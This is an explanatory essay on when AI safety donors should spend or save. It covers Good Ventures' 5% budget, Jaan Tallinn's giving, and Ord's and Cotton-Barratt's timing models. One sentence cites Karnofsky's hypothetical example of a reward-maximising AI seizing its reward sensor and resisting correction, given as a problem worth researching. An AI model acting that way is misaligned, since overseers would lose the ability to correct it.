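# Whether AI safety donors should spend now or save: the arguments of 2015 to 2021 and what followed

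## The choice between giving now and giving later

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Between 2015 and 2021, the donors who cared most about this danger held far more money than they gave away. Whether they should have given faster is a special case of an old question in philanthropy, which is whether to give a fixed sum today or invest it and give a larger sum later. A donor's choice can be measured by the spending rate, the share of available capital given away in a year.

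### The donors and what they could buy

The largest of these donors was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants were advised by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which began as a joint project of Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Around 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated in *When should an effective altruist donate?* that Good Ventures had potential assets of $11 billion and gave away over $200 million a year, or about 2% of those assets. AI safety received only part of this money, which also went to causes such as malaria nets and farm animals. According to *Giving Now vs. Later*, a 2015 Good Ventures policy statement, Moskovitz and Tuna meant to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes and leave no endowment, so they still had to decide when to give it.

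The other large donor who stayed with the cause throughout was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and invested early in the AI company DeepMind. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019. He held some of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and gave ether and bitcoin directly to at least one AI company for safety research. Since 2019 much of his giving has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which takes applications and has a changing group of assessors recommend grants. The fund started with about $2 million. Elon Musk paid for most of an early research grant programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and then turned to OpenAI.

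There were also thousands of smaller donors, many from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where their money or careers will do the most good.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky described the work Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. It included technical research, through academic centres, workshops or grants to individuals. One research problem he gave as an example was that a system trained to maximise a reward signal might, if capable enough, seize control of the sensor that reports the reward and resist anyone who tried to correct it. He also wanted to fund independent analysis of what governments and companies should do as AI advanced, and fellowships to train people to understand both machine learning and its risks.

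AI safety was a tiny field. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two organisations, and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016.

### The basic comparison

Suppose a donor invests $1 million in shares and earns 5% a year after inflation. That rate is a reasonable guess, since *The case for investing to give later* (2020), by Sjir Hoeijmakers, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, cites a Credit Suisse estimate of about 5% for world equities from 1900 to 2019. After 20 years the donor would have $1 million × 1.05²⁰, or about $2.65 million.

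Whether waiting is worth it depends on how much good a dollar does at each date. If a dollar given in year 20 does as much good as a dollar given now, waiting does 2.65 times as much good overall. If it does half as much, waiting still does about a third more. The two options tie when a later dollar does 1/2.65, or about 38%, of the good that a dollar does today. Saving therefore does more good if the good that a dollar does falls by less than about 4.8% a year.

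The investment return gets the most attention because it is easy to quantify, but MacAskill suspects that it matters least. At 5% a year, a sum grows 4.3-fold in thirty years, while charities can differ in cost-effectiveness by much more. He compares about $3,500 to save a life with bednets and about $7 million to save one through extra US government spending, a 2,000-fold difference. If waiting lets a donor learn something on that scale, or makes them miss an opportunity on that scale, the gain or loss far exceeds the investment return.

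Diminishing returns also complicate the calculation. Each further dollar spent in the same period does less good than the one before, because the best projects get funded first. A donor with a few thousand dollars gives too little for this to matter much, but it mattered a great deal for Good Ventures, since even 1% of its assets was many times what the whole field spent in 2016. Diminishing returns give a large donor a reason to spread spending over time. A small donor also has to watch what large donors are doing, because a dollar does more good before like-minded donors put a lot of money into a cause than after.

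The other is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a donor counts later benefits for less. People discount for two reasons. The first is impatience, which most moral philosophers reject as a basis for giving. MacAskill observes that a bomb hidden in a wood and timed to kill a child in a century seems no less wrong than one timed for next week. The second is the chance that the money will be gone or useless when the time comes, which matters even to donors who reject impatience. The Stern Review on climate change used 0.1% a year for the possibility of human extinction. Hoeijmakers adds the chance that the donor, or whoever later controls the fund, stops caring about the original purpose. He guesses 2% a year for a committed donor who takes legal precautions, but is quite uncertain. A 2% yearly risk of losing everything, compounded over 20 years, raises the break-even point in the example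 from 38% to 56%.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

Apart from investment returns, the case for waiting rests on better knowledge. Charity research was young in these years and research into AI risk was younger, so a donor could expect to choose better later, often without extra effort, because other people would do the research. Projects might improve too, and the best grant of the decade may be to an organisation that nobody has founded yet.

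MacAskill has a small model of a strategy he calls "watch then pounce". In it, the best current project is worth 1 per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new project worth 2 turns up; if it does not, the value of the best existing project falls by 20%. Saving beats giving at once in this model, even though opportunities get worse on average. After seven years the chance that the better project has appeared is 52%, and 52% of 2 is 1.04, slightly more than the 1 available today, even before counting any investment return. The result depends on the spread of possible outcomes, because a saver can take advantage of good surprises.

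The oldest argument for giving now is that the benefits of a gift compound. Someone who receives a cash grant buys an iron roof, saves on repairs and invests the difference, and studies have put the yearly return on such purchases well above the stock market's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Giving now vs. later* that this does not settle the matter, because the high return is temporary. The gains then spread through the economy and grow at the pace of the economy as a whole, which is slower than invested money grows. A donor who waits a year still gets the period of high returns, only a year later, and so trades a year of growth at the economy's rate for a year at the market's higher rate.

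Gifts whose gains flow back to the same purpose are an exception, and they include much of what AI safety donors wanted to fund. A fellowship may train a researcher who later supervises five more. Research into which grants work improves later grants. A group that recruits donors can bring in more than it costs. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, estimated that it raised at least $6 for effective charities per dollar spent. MacAskill, who reports the figure and co-founded the group, concedes that opportunities this good will become fully funded if many donors pursue them. Until then, they are investments in the ordinary sense and may return more than shares.

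Neglect is another reason to give early. When two organisations make up nearly the whole field, a grant that funds a third can change what the field studies. The same grant may have very little effect once governments and companies have taken up the subject.

The danger from AI may also arrive before donors spend what they saved. The economist Robin Hanson thinks most people who want to help should save, but in *If More Now, Less Later* he grants that a time of unusual need or danger would be a good reason to give now.

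### How the date of AGI enters the sum

For most causes, the chance that waiting makes the money useless is small and roughly steady. There will probably still be poor people to help in 20 years, and it would be good if there weren't. Money for AI safety may become useless once AGI exists, because either the AGI is safe and there is little safety research left to do, or it is unsafe and the research is too late. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* explains that spending more now makes it more likely that researchers finish enough work if AGI comes soon, while saving more pays for more research in total if AGI comes late and leaves more money for other good things afterwards.

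So a donor's timelines, meaning their probabilities for when AGI or something comparable will arrive, act as a discount rate. In the example of $1 million at 5% for 20 years, suppose the money is worthless for safety if AGI arrives before the 20 years are up.

| Chance that AGI arrives within 20 years | Expected usable money in year 20 | Good a later dollar must do, compared with one today |
|---|---|---|
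| 0% | $2.65 million | 38% |
| 10% | $2.39 million | 42% |
| 25% | $1.99 million | 50% |
| 50% | $1.33 million | 75% |
| 75% | $0.66 million | 151% |

If the chance of early arrival is above about 62%, saving does less good than giving now, even if a dollar would do just as much good in year 20 as it does today. A modest chance of early arrival hardly changes the result. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Putting 10% into the table means that a later dollar must do 42% as much good as a dollar now to justify saving, rather than 38%. Someone with that view could reasonably save most of the money if this were the only consideration.

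Karnofsky thought of 20 years as urgent because philanthropy tends to work by helping fields and institutions grow, which takes a long time. Donors also have to give the money well before anyone can use the results. In its estimates for the grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, AI Impacts assumed that none of the money was spent that year and that nearly a third was spent after 2017. A donor's deadline therefore falls some years before AGI arrives, and the risk that matters is missing that earlier date.

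The same risk undermines "watch then pounce". If MacAskill's model includes a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and makes the saved money useless, the saver has to wait nine or ten years to break even instead of seven. At 12% a year, waiting never breaks even, because AGI is more likely to arrive than a better project is to appear.

Long timelines can also weaken the case for acting today, because transformative AI may look so unlike current systems that research done now would probably prove irrelevant. Karnofsky once put significant weight on this argument. He changed his mind partly because he came to take seriously the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him problems worth working on whenever it arrives.

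### Why money stays unspent

A low spending rate looks the same from outside whatever its cause, and there are at least three causes to tell apart.

In 2015, Good Ventures openly chose to save, setting its giving at a small fraction of its capital to preserve its options while its advisers learned. A donor who saves because AGI seems far away should spend if it starts to seem near.

A donor who wants to give may not find good grants. Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" projects in AI safety and described Open Philanthropy as short on staff capacity relative to funding. A few years later, *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety* judged that the large funders were probably willing to spend more than existing organisations could absorb. In this situation, news about AGI does not by itself increase spending, because the donors were already willing to give. Spending more requires hiring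 grantmakers and starting organisations, which takes years.

A donor's assets may also grow faster than the grants. If a fortune of $1 billion doubles while yearly grants rise from $50 million to $75 million, the spending rate falls from 5% to 3.75%, even though the donor is giving 50% more and never decided to lower the rate. Cryptocurrency and shares in young companies can easily outgrow a donor's grants in this way, and a founder may be unable to sell quickly even when willing. Tallinn tried to tie his giving to the value of his assets. In 2020 he pledged to give, each year for five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price for one unit of ether. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports that this came to $14.4 million for 2021 and that he gave $22 million. He added that if the price held, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process for choosing grants could not handle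 the sums on its own. By 2024 the same formula required $42 million, and he gave $51 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

His remark about the fund shows that the causes overlap, since rising assets led to a shortage of grantmaking. Good Ventures also had mixed reasons for caution in 2015, when it chose to save in large part because it could not yet give well. In the discussion under *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, one commenter doubted that timelines affected Open Philanthropy's savings rate at all, and thought the rate depended on whether it could find good projects. Someone replied that the best spending rate might be irrelevant if there was nothing to spend on, but that it still mattered to anyone who could expand the field's capacity. Donors also had to decide how fast to hire and how many new organisations to seed, and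 one who expected AGI within ten years would have had reason to decide differently from one who expected it in fifty.

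## First arguments about when safety work is worth most, 2014 to 2015

Two papers from Oxford, written in 2014 and 2015, are about when safety labour does the most good. Labour here means the time that researchers and organisers put in. The answer can be different for donors' money.

### Ord on the timing of labour

Work to reduce existential risks, the dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, may go on for decades. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, argued that the value of an hour of this work depends heavily on the decade in which someone does it.

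His main reason for delay is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn at the end that AI was not the biggest danger, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, gives another example, in which researchers spend years making deep neural networks safe and then AGI turns out to run on something else. So far, the leading systems are still deep neural networks. But as Ord notes in *Broad timelines* (2026), large language models did not exist nine years earlier, so a researcher in 2014 could have chosen to work on deep neural networks and still been unable to study the kind that came to matter.

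Other considerations favour early work. One is course setting. If a movement trains specialists in one risk when it should train generalists, more people get the wrong training each year until it notices. Another is self-improvement, which includes anything that makes a person or an organisation permanently better at the job. People take degrees at the start of their careers so that they have longer to use them. Ord imagines an organisation that can raise $10,000 a year after costs and learns how to raise $1 million. Learning this a year earlier would raise an extra $990,000.

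The consideration with the largest numbers is growth. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause may produce a hundred hours of work later, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thought a young movement could grow by more than 10% a year until it had reached the people most naturally interested, and would then level off. He also thought growing too fast was risky, because too many newcomers at once can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

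Ord's last consideration is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. If a theory of safe AI needs four such steps of five years each, it will take 20 years whether 50 researchers work on it or 5,000. Ord was less sure of this effect than of any other. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

AI safety researchers also disagreed about whether safety research is harder to divide among many people than other AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that building unsafe AI probably takes fewer sequential steps than building "friendly" AI and is easier to divide up. If so, a late surge of effort would speed up unsafe AI more than friendly AI. Christiano appears to reject the claim that safety research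 is harder to divide, according to an answer under *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, but nobody in the exchange had measured how easily either kind of research can be divided.

Ord concluded that people should spend the coming decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He included money, political influence and committed supporters among the things to build up first, because they would be useful whatever the problem turned out to be. He thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. These figures are guesses for which he offered no data.

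The advice also depends on how much time is left before human-level AI. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group. That left 25 to 35 years, long enough for recruits to finish their training and recruit others. If only ten years were left, much of the growth from recruiting would come too late.

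Ord made an exception for early research that serves growth. Some is needed to find out whether a risk is real, and some to make the subject respectable enough for academics to take up. One reader went further, saying that a movement needs something to build around, and that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research. If this is right, research and growth are much harder to separate than Ord's ranking suggests, because a good early paper may bring in more people than direct recruiting.

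### Cotton-Barratt's case for the early scenario

Another reader considered a case in which AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years and most safety research would happen after year 20. A researcher working now would then contribute a much larger share of the total effort if AI arrived in 10 years than if it arrived in 50. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled this idea in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015).

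His argument starts from uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. If it comes soon, only the people already working on safety can do anything about it, whereas if it comes late, a larger field in a richer world will have decades to work on it. Research has diminishing returns, so an extra year of work does more good in the early scenario, where less work will be done in total. Nearsightedness, which Ord saw as a reason to wait, is another reason to favour the early scenario, because researchers can better guess what AGI will look like if it resembles the systems they already have. Safety work should therefore lean towards early scenarios more than their probability alone would justify.

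The model needs a rule for how fast returns diminish. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt supposed that a problem gives way once people have put in some amount of work, and that nobody knows that amount even to the nearest power of ten. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between x and y on a logarithmic scale, then

chance of success after z units of work = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

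Each doubling of the work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one extra unit adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). So the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total work people will do before the deadline. That total includes future work, because solving an easy part of the problem now only saves a later researcher from doing it.

Cotton-Barratt defines the early scenario as AGI within 20 years and the late one as AGI 20 to 70 years away. He leaves out anything later. The table shows a worked case of each. Its ratios are the median estimates he collected from colleagues at the institute. The absolute figures are illustrative and assume that the problem could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. A relevance of 1 means work done now is as well aimed as work done just before AGI.

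| | AGI within 20 years | AGI in 20 to 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the scenario | 18% | 82% |
| All work done before AGI | 1,000 researcher-years | 10,000 researcher-years |
| Relevance of work done now | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Added chance of success from 10 more researcher-years, at relevance 1 | 0.109 points | 0.011 points |
| The same, after allowing for relevance and the chance of the scenario | 0.0117 points | 0.0036 points |

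The extra work does about 3.3 times as much good when it targets the early scenario, although that scenario is less than a quarter as likely as the late one. The calculation simplifies to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, where 0.22 is the early scenario's probability divided by the late scenario's, 1.5 is the same ratio for relevance, and 10 is the total work in the late scenario divided by the total in the early one.

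With the other two medians fixed, the early AGI scenario must have a probability of at least about 6% for work on it to be more valuable than work on the late scenario. At 1%, a figure Cotton-Barratt uses as an example elsewhere in the report, work on the late scenario is nearly seven times as valuable. At even odds, work on the early scenario is 15 times as valuable.

The result also depends on the logarithmic rule. If the value of extra work instead fell with the square root of the total, the tenfold difference in resources would change that value by a factor of only about 3.2, and the two scenarios would be almost equal. Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions.

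His colleagues' estimates also varied widely. Eight of them put the ratio of probabilities at between 0.17 and 1.7. The five estimates he had for relevance ran from 0.5 to 3, and the five for total work ran from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest answers together gives about 0.1 and multiplying the highest gives about 150, so the 3.3 is the middle of a very wide range of opinion at a single institute.

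The model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt built another model with the opposite assumption, in which work on each scenario grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done. Anyone who raises the total so far by 1% then raises it by 1% at every later date, so the value of new work depends on how much people have already done. Suppose they have put 100 researcher-years into the early scenario and 300 into the late one, which matches the median estimate of three to one. Ten more researcher-years would add 10% to the early total or 3.3% to the late one. Weighting these by 18% and 82% gives 1.8 and 2.7, so in this model work on the late scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

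He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. This supports the fairly modest conclusion that the two kinds of work have similar value and that a very good project of either kind beats an average project of the other. He thought the models "weakly suggest" putting more into early scenarios. He also thought work on late scenarios was useful mainly for attracting more people, which is close to what Ord had said.

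Cotton-Barratt also gave a psychological reason to expect too little work on early scenarios. If AGI does not come soon, people will think in hindsight that it was never going to come soon, and anyone who spent 20 years preparing for it will look silly. He admitted that a preference for near and concrete things could have the opposite effect.

It was less clear what the work would consist of. When asked about this under *Report allocating risk mitigation across time*, his post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, he suggested studying the most likely designs for AGI, working on ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could learn values easily. He conceded that all of these might be useless. Kumar reports that the Future of Life Institute's grant programme later recommended $119,670 for a project to extend the model and get better estimates for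 it.

### What changes when the resource is money

In response to the same announcement, someone suggested that the Future of Life Institute use the argument when it gave away Musk's money. Applying the argument to donations requires care, because a donor who gives nothing in 2015 still has the money later, probably with interest, while a researcher who does no safety work that year cannot save the time for 2035. Cotton-Barratt's first model compares two uses of an hour that someone has to use now, so it leaves out the donor's option to keep the money and decide later.

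On the table's figures, a donor who can fund ten researcher-years adds 0.0117 points to the chance of success by spending now on the early scenario. If the donor instead invests the money for 20 years at 5% a year after inflation, it will fund about 26.5 researcher-years, assuming salaries rise only as fast as prices. The money is useless if AGI has already arrived. Otherwise, the donor can spend it on the late scenario, with 20 more years of knowledge about what to fund. Saving then does more good than spending now if the relevance of the work has risen from 0.4 to at least 0.5. If researchers' pay rises 2% a year faster than prices, relevance has to reach about 0.74. A donor could therefore accept every number in the labour model, agree that today's researchers should work on the early scenario, and still save.

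Ord's essay is even easier to reconcile with saving. He lists investment as a form of growth: the money earned from an hour of work now can be invested to buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. Nearsightedness hardly affects saved money, because the donor has not yet committed it to a theory of what will go wrong.

The case for spending early has to rest on things that money cannot buy at short notice, such as experienced researchers. A donor who saves until AGI looks close can hire only people who have already spent years learning the subject. The same problem applies to research whose steps must be done in order. If the steps take 20 years and nobody has started them by year 19, no amount of money will finish them by year 20. An early grant that trains people or starts such research gives later donors trained researchers or partly finished work to build on. The spending models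 of 2021 and 2022 treat field growth as this kind of investment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on the theory of safe AI, wrote in its July 2015 post *Why Now Matters* that it would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. That preference makes sense only if money is worth about 15% more for each year sooner it arrives, which is about three times the long-run return on shares. MIRI expected large funders to enter the field within five years, after which money would be easier to find. It also thought that researchers could still influence what the new field studied, and that an expansion starting in 2018 might miss chances that were open in 2015. The post was a fundraising appeal, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but the reasoning fits Ord's account of growth and course setting, and it applies to money.

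Cotton-Barratt addressed the question of money directly five years later, in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020). He argued that although a grant is spending for the individual donor, most grants for research, training and recruitment were investments for the whole group of people who shared the donor's aims. He believed that the movement's resources had grown much faster than the stock market over the previous 20 years.

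Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year, well above the return on shares. But some of that growth would have happened without any particular donor, so it doesn't show that each extra grant beats the market. Max Daniel raised a harder objection in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post. A movement can grow quickly only for a while, he argued, so paying for its growth now may just bring the fast period forward. This is Christiano's argument about cash grants, applied to recruits.

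Daniel thought the objection mostly failed, because recruits, unlike the sellers of iron roofs, go on working for the donor's purpose after the fast growth ends. But he said his answer worked fully only for resources that could be moved to another cause if necessary, and not for AI safety researchers who would never change fields, for example. That limit matters less to a donor set on AI safety, who wants such researchers anyway. It matters a good deal to a funder like Good Ventures, which had other causes to fund and might want the money back for them.

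Forethought roughly estimates that people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover have the most influence if AI research becomes fully automated towards the early end of a range of two to ten years. Funders have the most influence if it happens towards the late end, because new projects and new staff take time to absorb large sums. Forethought had far larger sums in mind than the field was spending in 2015, but spending money then also required hiring people.

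Cotton-Barratt leaned towards giving in 2020, though he said this judgement was not very robust. He did not want the movement to spend all its capital within a year, because the grants would get much worse long before the money ran out. Good investments in people also take years to pay off, and he wanted donors to keep enough money to fund the best opportunities that came up in the meantime.

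## Good Ventures' 5% budget and the last dollar, 2015 to 2016

In November 2015, GiveWell had to recommend how much Good Ventures should give to GiveWell's top charities, which mostly fight disease and poverty in poor countries. GiveWell had studied these charities about as thoroughly as it could, and Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to more than $100 million. The right sum depended on how much good the money would do if Good Ventures saved it to give later. *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes the rule GiveWell's staff settled on, which also covered Open Philanthropy's grants in other causes, including AI safety.

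### The 5% budget

The rule capped each year's grants at 5% of the capital available to Moskovitz and Tuna. One of GiveWell's reasons for the figure was that US law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% a year, so a donor who gives less is giving slowly by the standards of large foundations. The law hardly affected the couple, who held most of the money as personal wealth. GiveWell's other reason was that they could expect to earn roughly 5% a year after inflation, so giving at that rate would keep their capital about constant.

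The cap had to be temporary if the couple were to give away nearly all of their money in their lifetimes, because it would keep their fortune constant. GiveWell expected Open Philanthropy to eventually reach "peak capacity", with enough staff and experience to judge grants on the largest scale it would ever need, and thought giving should peak at the same time. It set no date for this. Until then, it wanted to keep its options open for most of the money.

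A 5% cap is less restrictive than it may sound. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, earns 5% a year and wants to give it all away over 40 years. The donor could do this by giving $583 million every year, which is 5.8% of the starting sum. If the donor instead gives 5% a year for the first ten years, they must give $651 million a year for the remaining 30. If they give only 1.5% a year for the first ten, the fortune grows to about $14 billion, and they must then give nearly $920 million a year. A donor who starts slowly therefore needs much more grantmaking capacity later.

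In a case study, Arrillaga-Andreessen (2015) reports that Good Ventures gave $39 million in 2014 without a single full-time employee, while foundations giving more than $50 million a year typically had between 15 and 50. Moskovitz and Tuna were already planning to give tens of millions of dollars a year for several years and then hundreds of millions. Open Philanthropy spent 2015 mostly on hiring and roughly doubled its team.

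None of GiveWell's reasons for the cap concerned when AGI would arrive. A funder with an equally small staff would have had the same reasons to start slowly even if it funded only malaria work.

### From cash transfers to the last dollar

A grant also had to do more good than giving the money directly to some of the poorest people in the world, as the charity GiveDirectly does. GiveWell chose this benchmark because a donor could give away very large sums this way at any time in the next couple of decades. Saved money could always do at least that much good, so a grant that did less was not worth making.

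The benchmark was demanding for grants that mainly helped Americans. GiveWell assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The average American had about 100 times the income of a GiveDirectly recipient, so a dollar spent on US policy had to produce more than $100 of benefit to Americans.

It was much less useful for AI safety. When a reader asked how GiveWell would compare cash transfers with work on global catastrophes, Karnofsky replied that nobody knew how to quantify the comparison and that he would rely on gut judgement if necessary. GiveWell also exempted grants whose main purpose was to learn about a new cause, and in 2015 nearly everything Open Philanthropy might do about AI fit that description.

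A year later, the 5% cap was still in place but the benchmark had changed. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning the final dollar Good Ventures would give from its present capital. Because that capital is limited, adding a $1 million grant today means dropping $1 million of grants later. The funder would sensibly drop the least valuable ones, which it would only have reached as the money ran out. Today's grant is worth making if it does more good than those.

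In 2015, GiveWell in effect assumed that Good Ventures' last dollar would go to cash transfers. By 2016 it estimated that its other top charities did three to seven times as much good per dollar as cash, although Karnofsky thought this estimate was probably too high. Under the 2015 assumption, Good Ventures should have given these charities as much as the budget allowed.

He no longer accepted that assumption because he could imagine several ways Open Philanthropy might find billions of dollars' worth of grants better than anything GiveWell recommended. It might conclude that the welfare of people in the far future mattered more than it had thought, or that the welfare of farm animals did. A cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness might become able to absorb far more money. Or something nobody had thought of might turn up. He gave each of these four an independent 10% chance of making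 the last dollar five times as good as a gift to the top charities today.

The chance that none of them comes true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one does. If a dollar given to the top charities today is worth 1, a saved dollar is worth 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7, even if it does no good in the other 66% of cases. With a fivefold gain, saving breaks even at a 20% chance. Good Ventures could still make cash transfers if nothing better turned up, and counting those would add roughly 0.1 to the value of a saved dollar.

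Karnofsky called this "one very rough way of thinking" about the question and described his conclusion as very tentative and unstable. The table shows how changing some of his assumptions affects the result. Like his sketch, it ignores investment returns and gives no value to cases in which none of the possibilities comes true.

| Version of the sketch | Chance that a use five times as good exists | Value of a saved dollar, where a gift to the top charities today is 1 |
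|---|---|---|
| As Karnofsky gave it | 34% | 1.72 |
| All four possibilities come true together or not at all | 10% | 0.50 |
| Without AI and pandemics | 27% | 1.36 |
| Without AI, pandemics and the far future | 19% | 0.95 |
| With a 10% chance that AI arrives first and makes the money useless | 34% | 1.55 |
| With a 50% chance that AI arrives first and makes the money useless | 34% | 0.86 |

The assumption that these possibilities are independent matters a lot. They are probably somewhat connected, since someone who comes to care more about the far future will usually also come to care more about AI risk. But even if those two count as one, the chance is still 27% and saving is still the better choice.

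### AI as a reason to keep the money

The possibility involving AI rested on Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, published in May 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

He put limited weight on surveys of experts because he believed most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three machine learning researchers who were friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other researchers, they listed important kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet do. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates implied a chance of 10% or more.

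The figure was a minimum. Karnofsky called it moderately robust and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He never gave a date by which he thought transformative AI was more likely than not, and he thought it could quite plausibly be more than a century away. It is hard to say whether he had long timelines in 2016, because he took a 20-year scenario seriously but didn't say how likely he thought a 40-year or 60-year one was.

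In the December post, Karnofsky wrote that in several years transformative AI might look "more robustly imminent", with billions of dollars' worth of ways to reduce the risk. He had not yet seen many such opportunities, though his staff were trying to build up a field that could offer them. This makes the prospect of AI a reason to save, whereas in the basic sum the chance of early arrival reduces the value of saved money. Both can be right, but keeping money for an AI emergency helps only if the funder sees AI coming and can then find good uses for billions of dollars before it arrives.

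His sketch leaves out the chance that AI arrives before the saved money is spent. Using his own figure of 10% for that chance lowers the value of a saved dollar from 1.72 to 1.55, so saving is still better. Spending now would be better only if the chance were above about 42%.

It might well have been that high. Open Philanthropy later specified that the 10% applied only to the period up to 2036, and a couple giving money away over their lifetimes might not spend the last dollar until decades after that. In the survey Ord had used, the leading AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2050. If Good Ventures kept the last dollar until then, with a 50% chance that AI would make it useless, giving it to the top charities immediately would do slightly more good. Investment returns, which the sketch also leaves out, would more than reverse this, since money that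 earns 5% a year grows about 5.5-fold in 35 years.

A month earlier, *Should Good Ventures focus on current giving opportunities* (2016), by former GiveWell employee Milan Griffes, had cited AI as a reason to give now. Griffes argued that an AI catastrophe would wipe out later opportunities to give, and that an AI that ended scarcity would leave little for philanthropists to do. He guessed that over the next 30 years there was a 5% chance of an end to scarcity, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 7% chance of some other global catastrophe. He multiplied each scenario's probability by how good the world would be in it, and got 6.12 for giving now and 0.3 for giving later.

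A commenter noticed that this calculation measures the wrong thing. Most of the 6.12 comes from the scenario without scarcity, which Griffes rated 100 times as good as the present. That world would be very good whether or not Good Ventures had given early, so its rating doesn't show how much difference an early gift makes. Griffes basically agreed. His probabilities are still useful, because together they give a 14% chance that saved money comes too late. In Karnofsky's sketch, that chance would lower the value of a saved dollar to about 1.48, which still favours saving.

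Removing AI and pandemics from the sketch altogether leaves the value at 1.36, so the 2016 case for saving rather than giving to the top charities did not depend on long timelines. Someone who thought AGI impossible could have accepted the argument and saved for the sake of farm animals, the far future or discoveries nobody had made yet.

The sketch also compares saving with giving to GiveWell's charities, so it does not show whether to make an AI safety grant now or in ten years. Karnofsky conceded that the new way of thinking about the last dollar was of very limited use for deciding on particular grants, because the answer depended on questions he could not settle. In practice, his staff approved grants that seemed reasonably good by the standards of their cause.

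### Giving below the cap

The cap did not limit what Good Ventures gave in either year. In 2015, Open Philanthropy finished investigating less than $20 million of grants. GiveWell separately recommended $44.4 million for its top charities, and Good Ventures had already made a large gift to GiveDirectly. In 2016, Open Philanthropy finished investigating over $100 million of grants, with another $50 million for the top charities.

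Neither post gives the dollar value of the 5%. If the capital was $10 billion, a round figure that one critic used, the cap was $500 million and the 2016 recommendations were about 1.5% of capital. At a 5% return, the capital would have grown by about $350 million that year after the grants.

Open Philanthropy was at first short of people. In April, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that management capacity was the bottleneck and that it would be difficult to hire more staff until the new ones needed less supervision. He didn't want to get around this by looking for grants that would use a lot of money and little time. He did want to start on the most outstanding causes soon, because he expected more philanthropists to take up similar work in later years, which would make Open Philanthropy's own contribution matter less.

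By the end of the year the explanation had changed. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky thought that Open Philanthropy could "fairly easily" increase its grantmaking further and still give reasonably well. But he planned to hold grants and programme staff at about the same level in 2017, because he first wanted clearer views on how to divide money among people alive today, animals and the prevention of global catastrophes.

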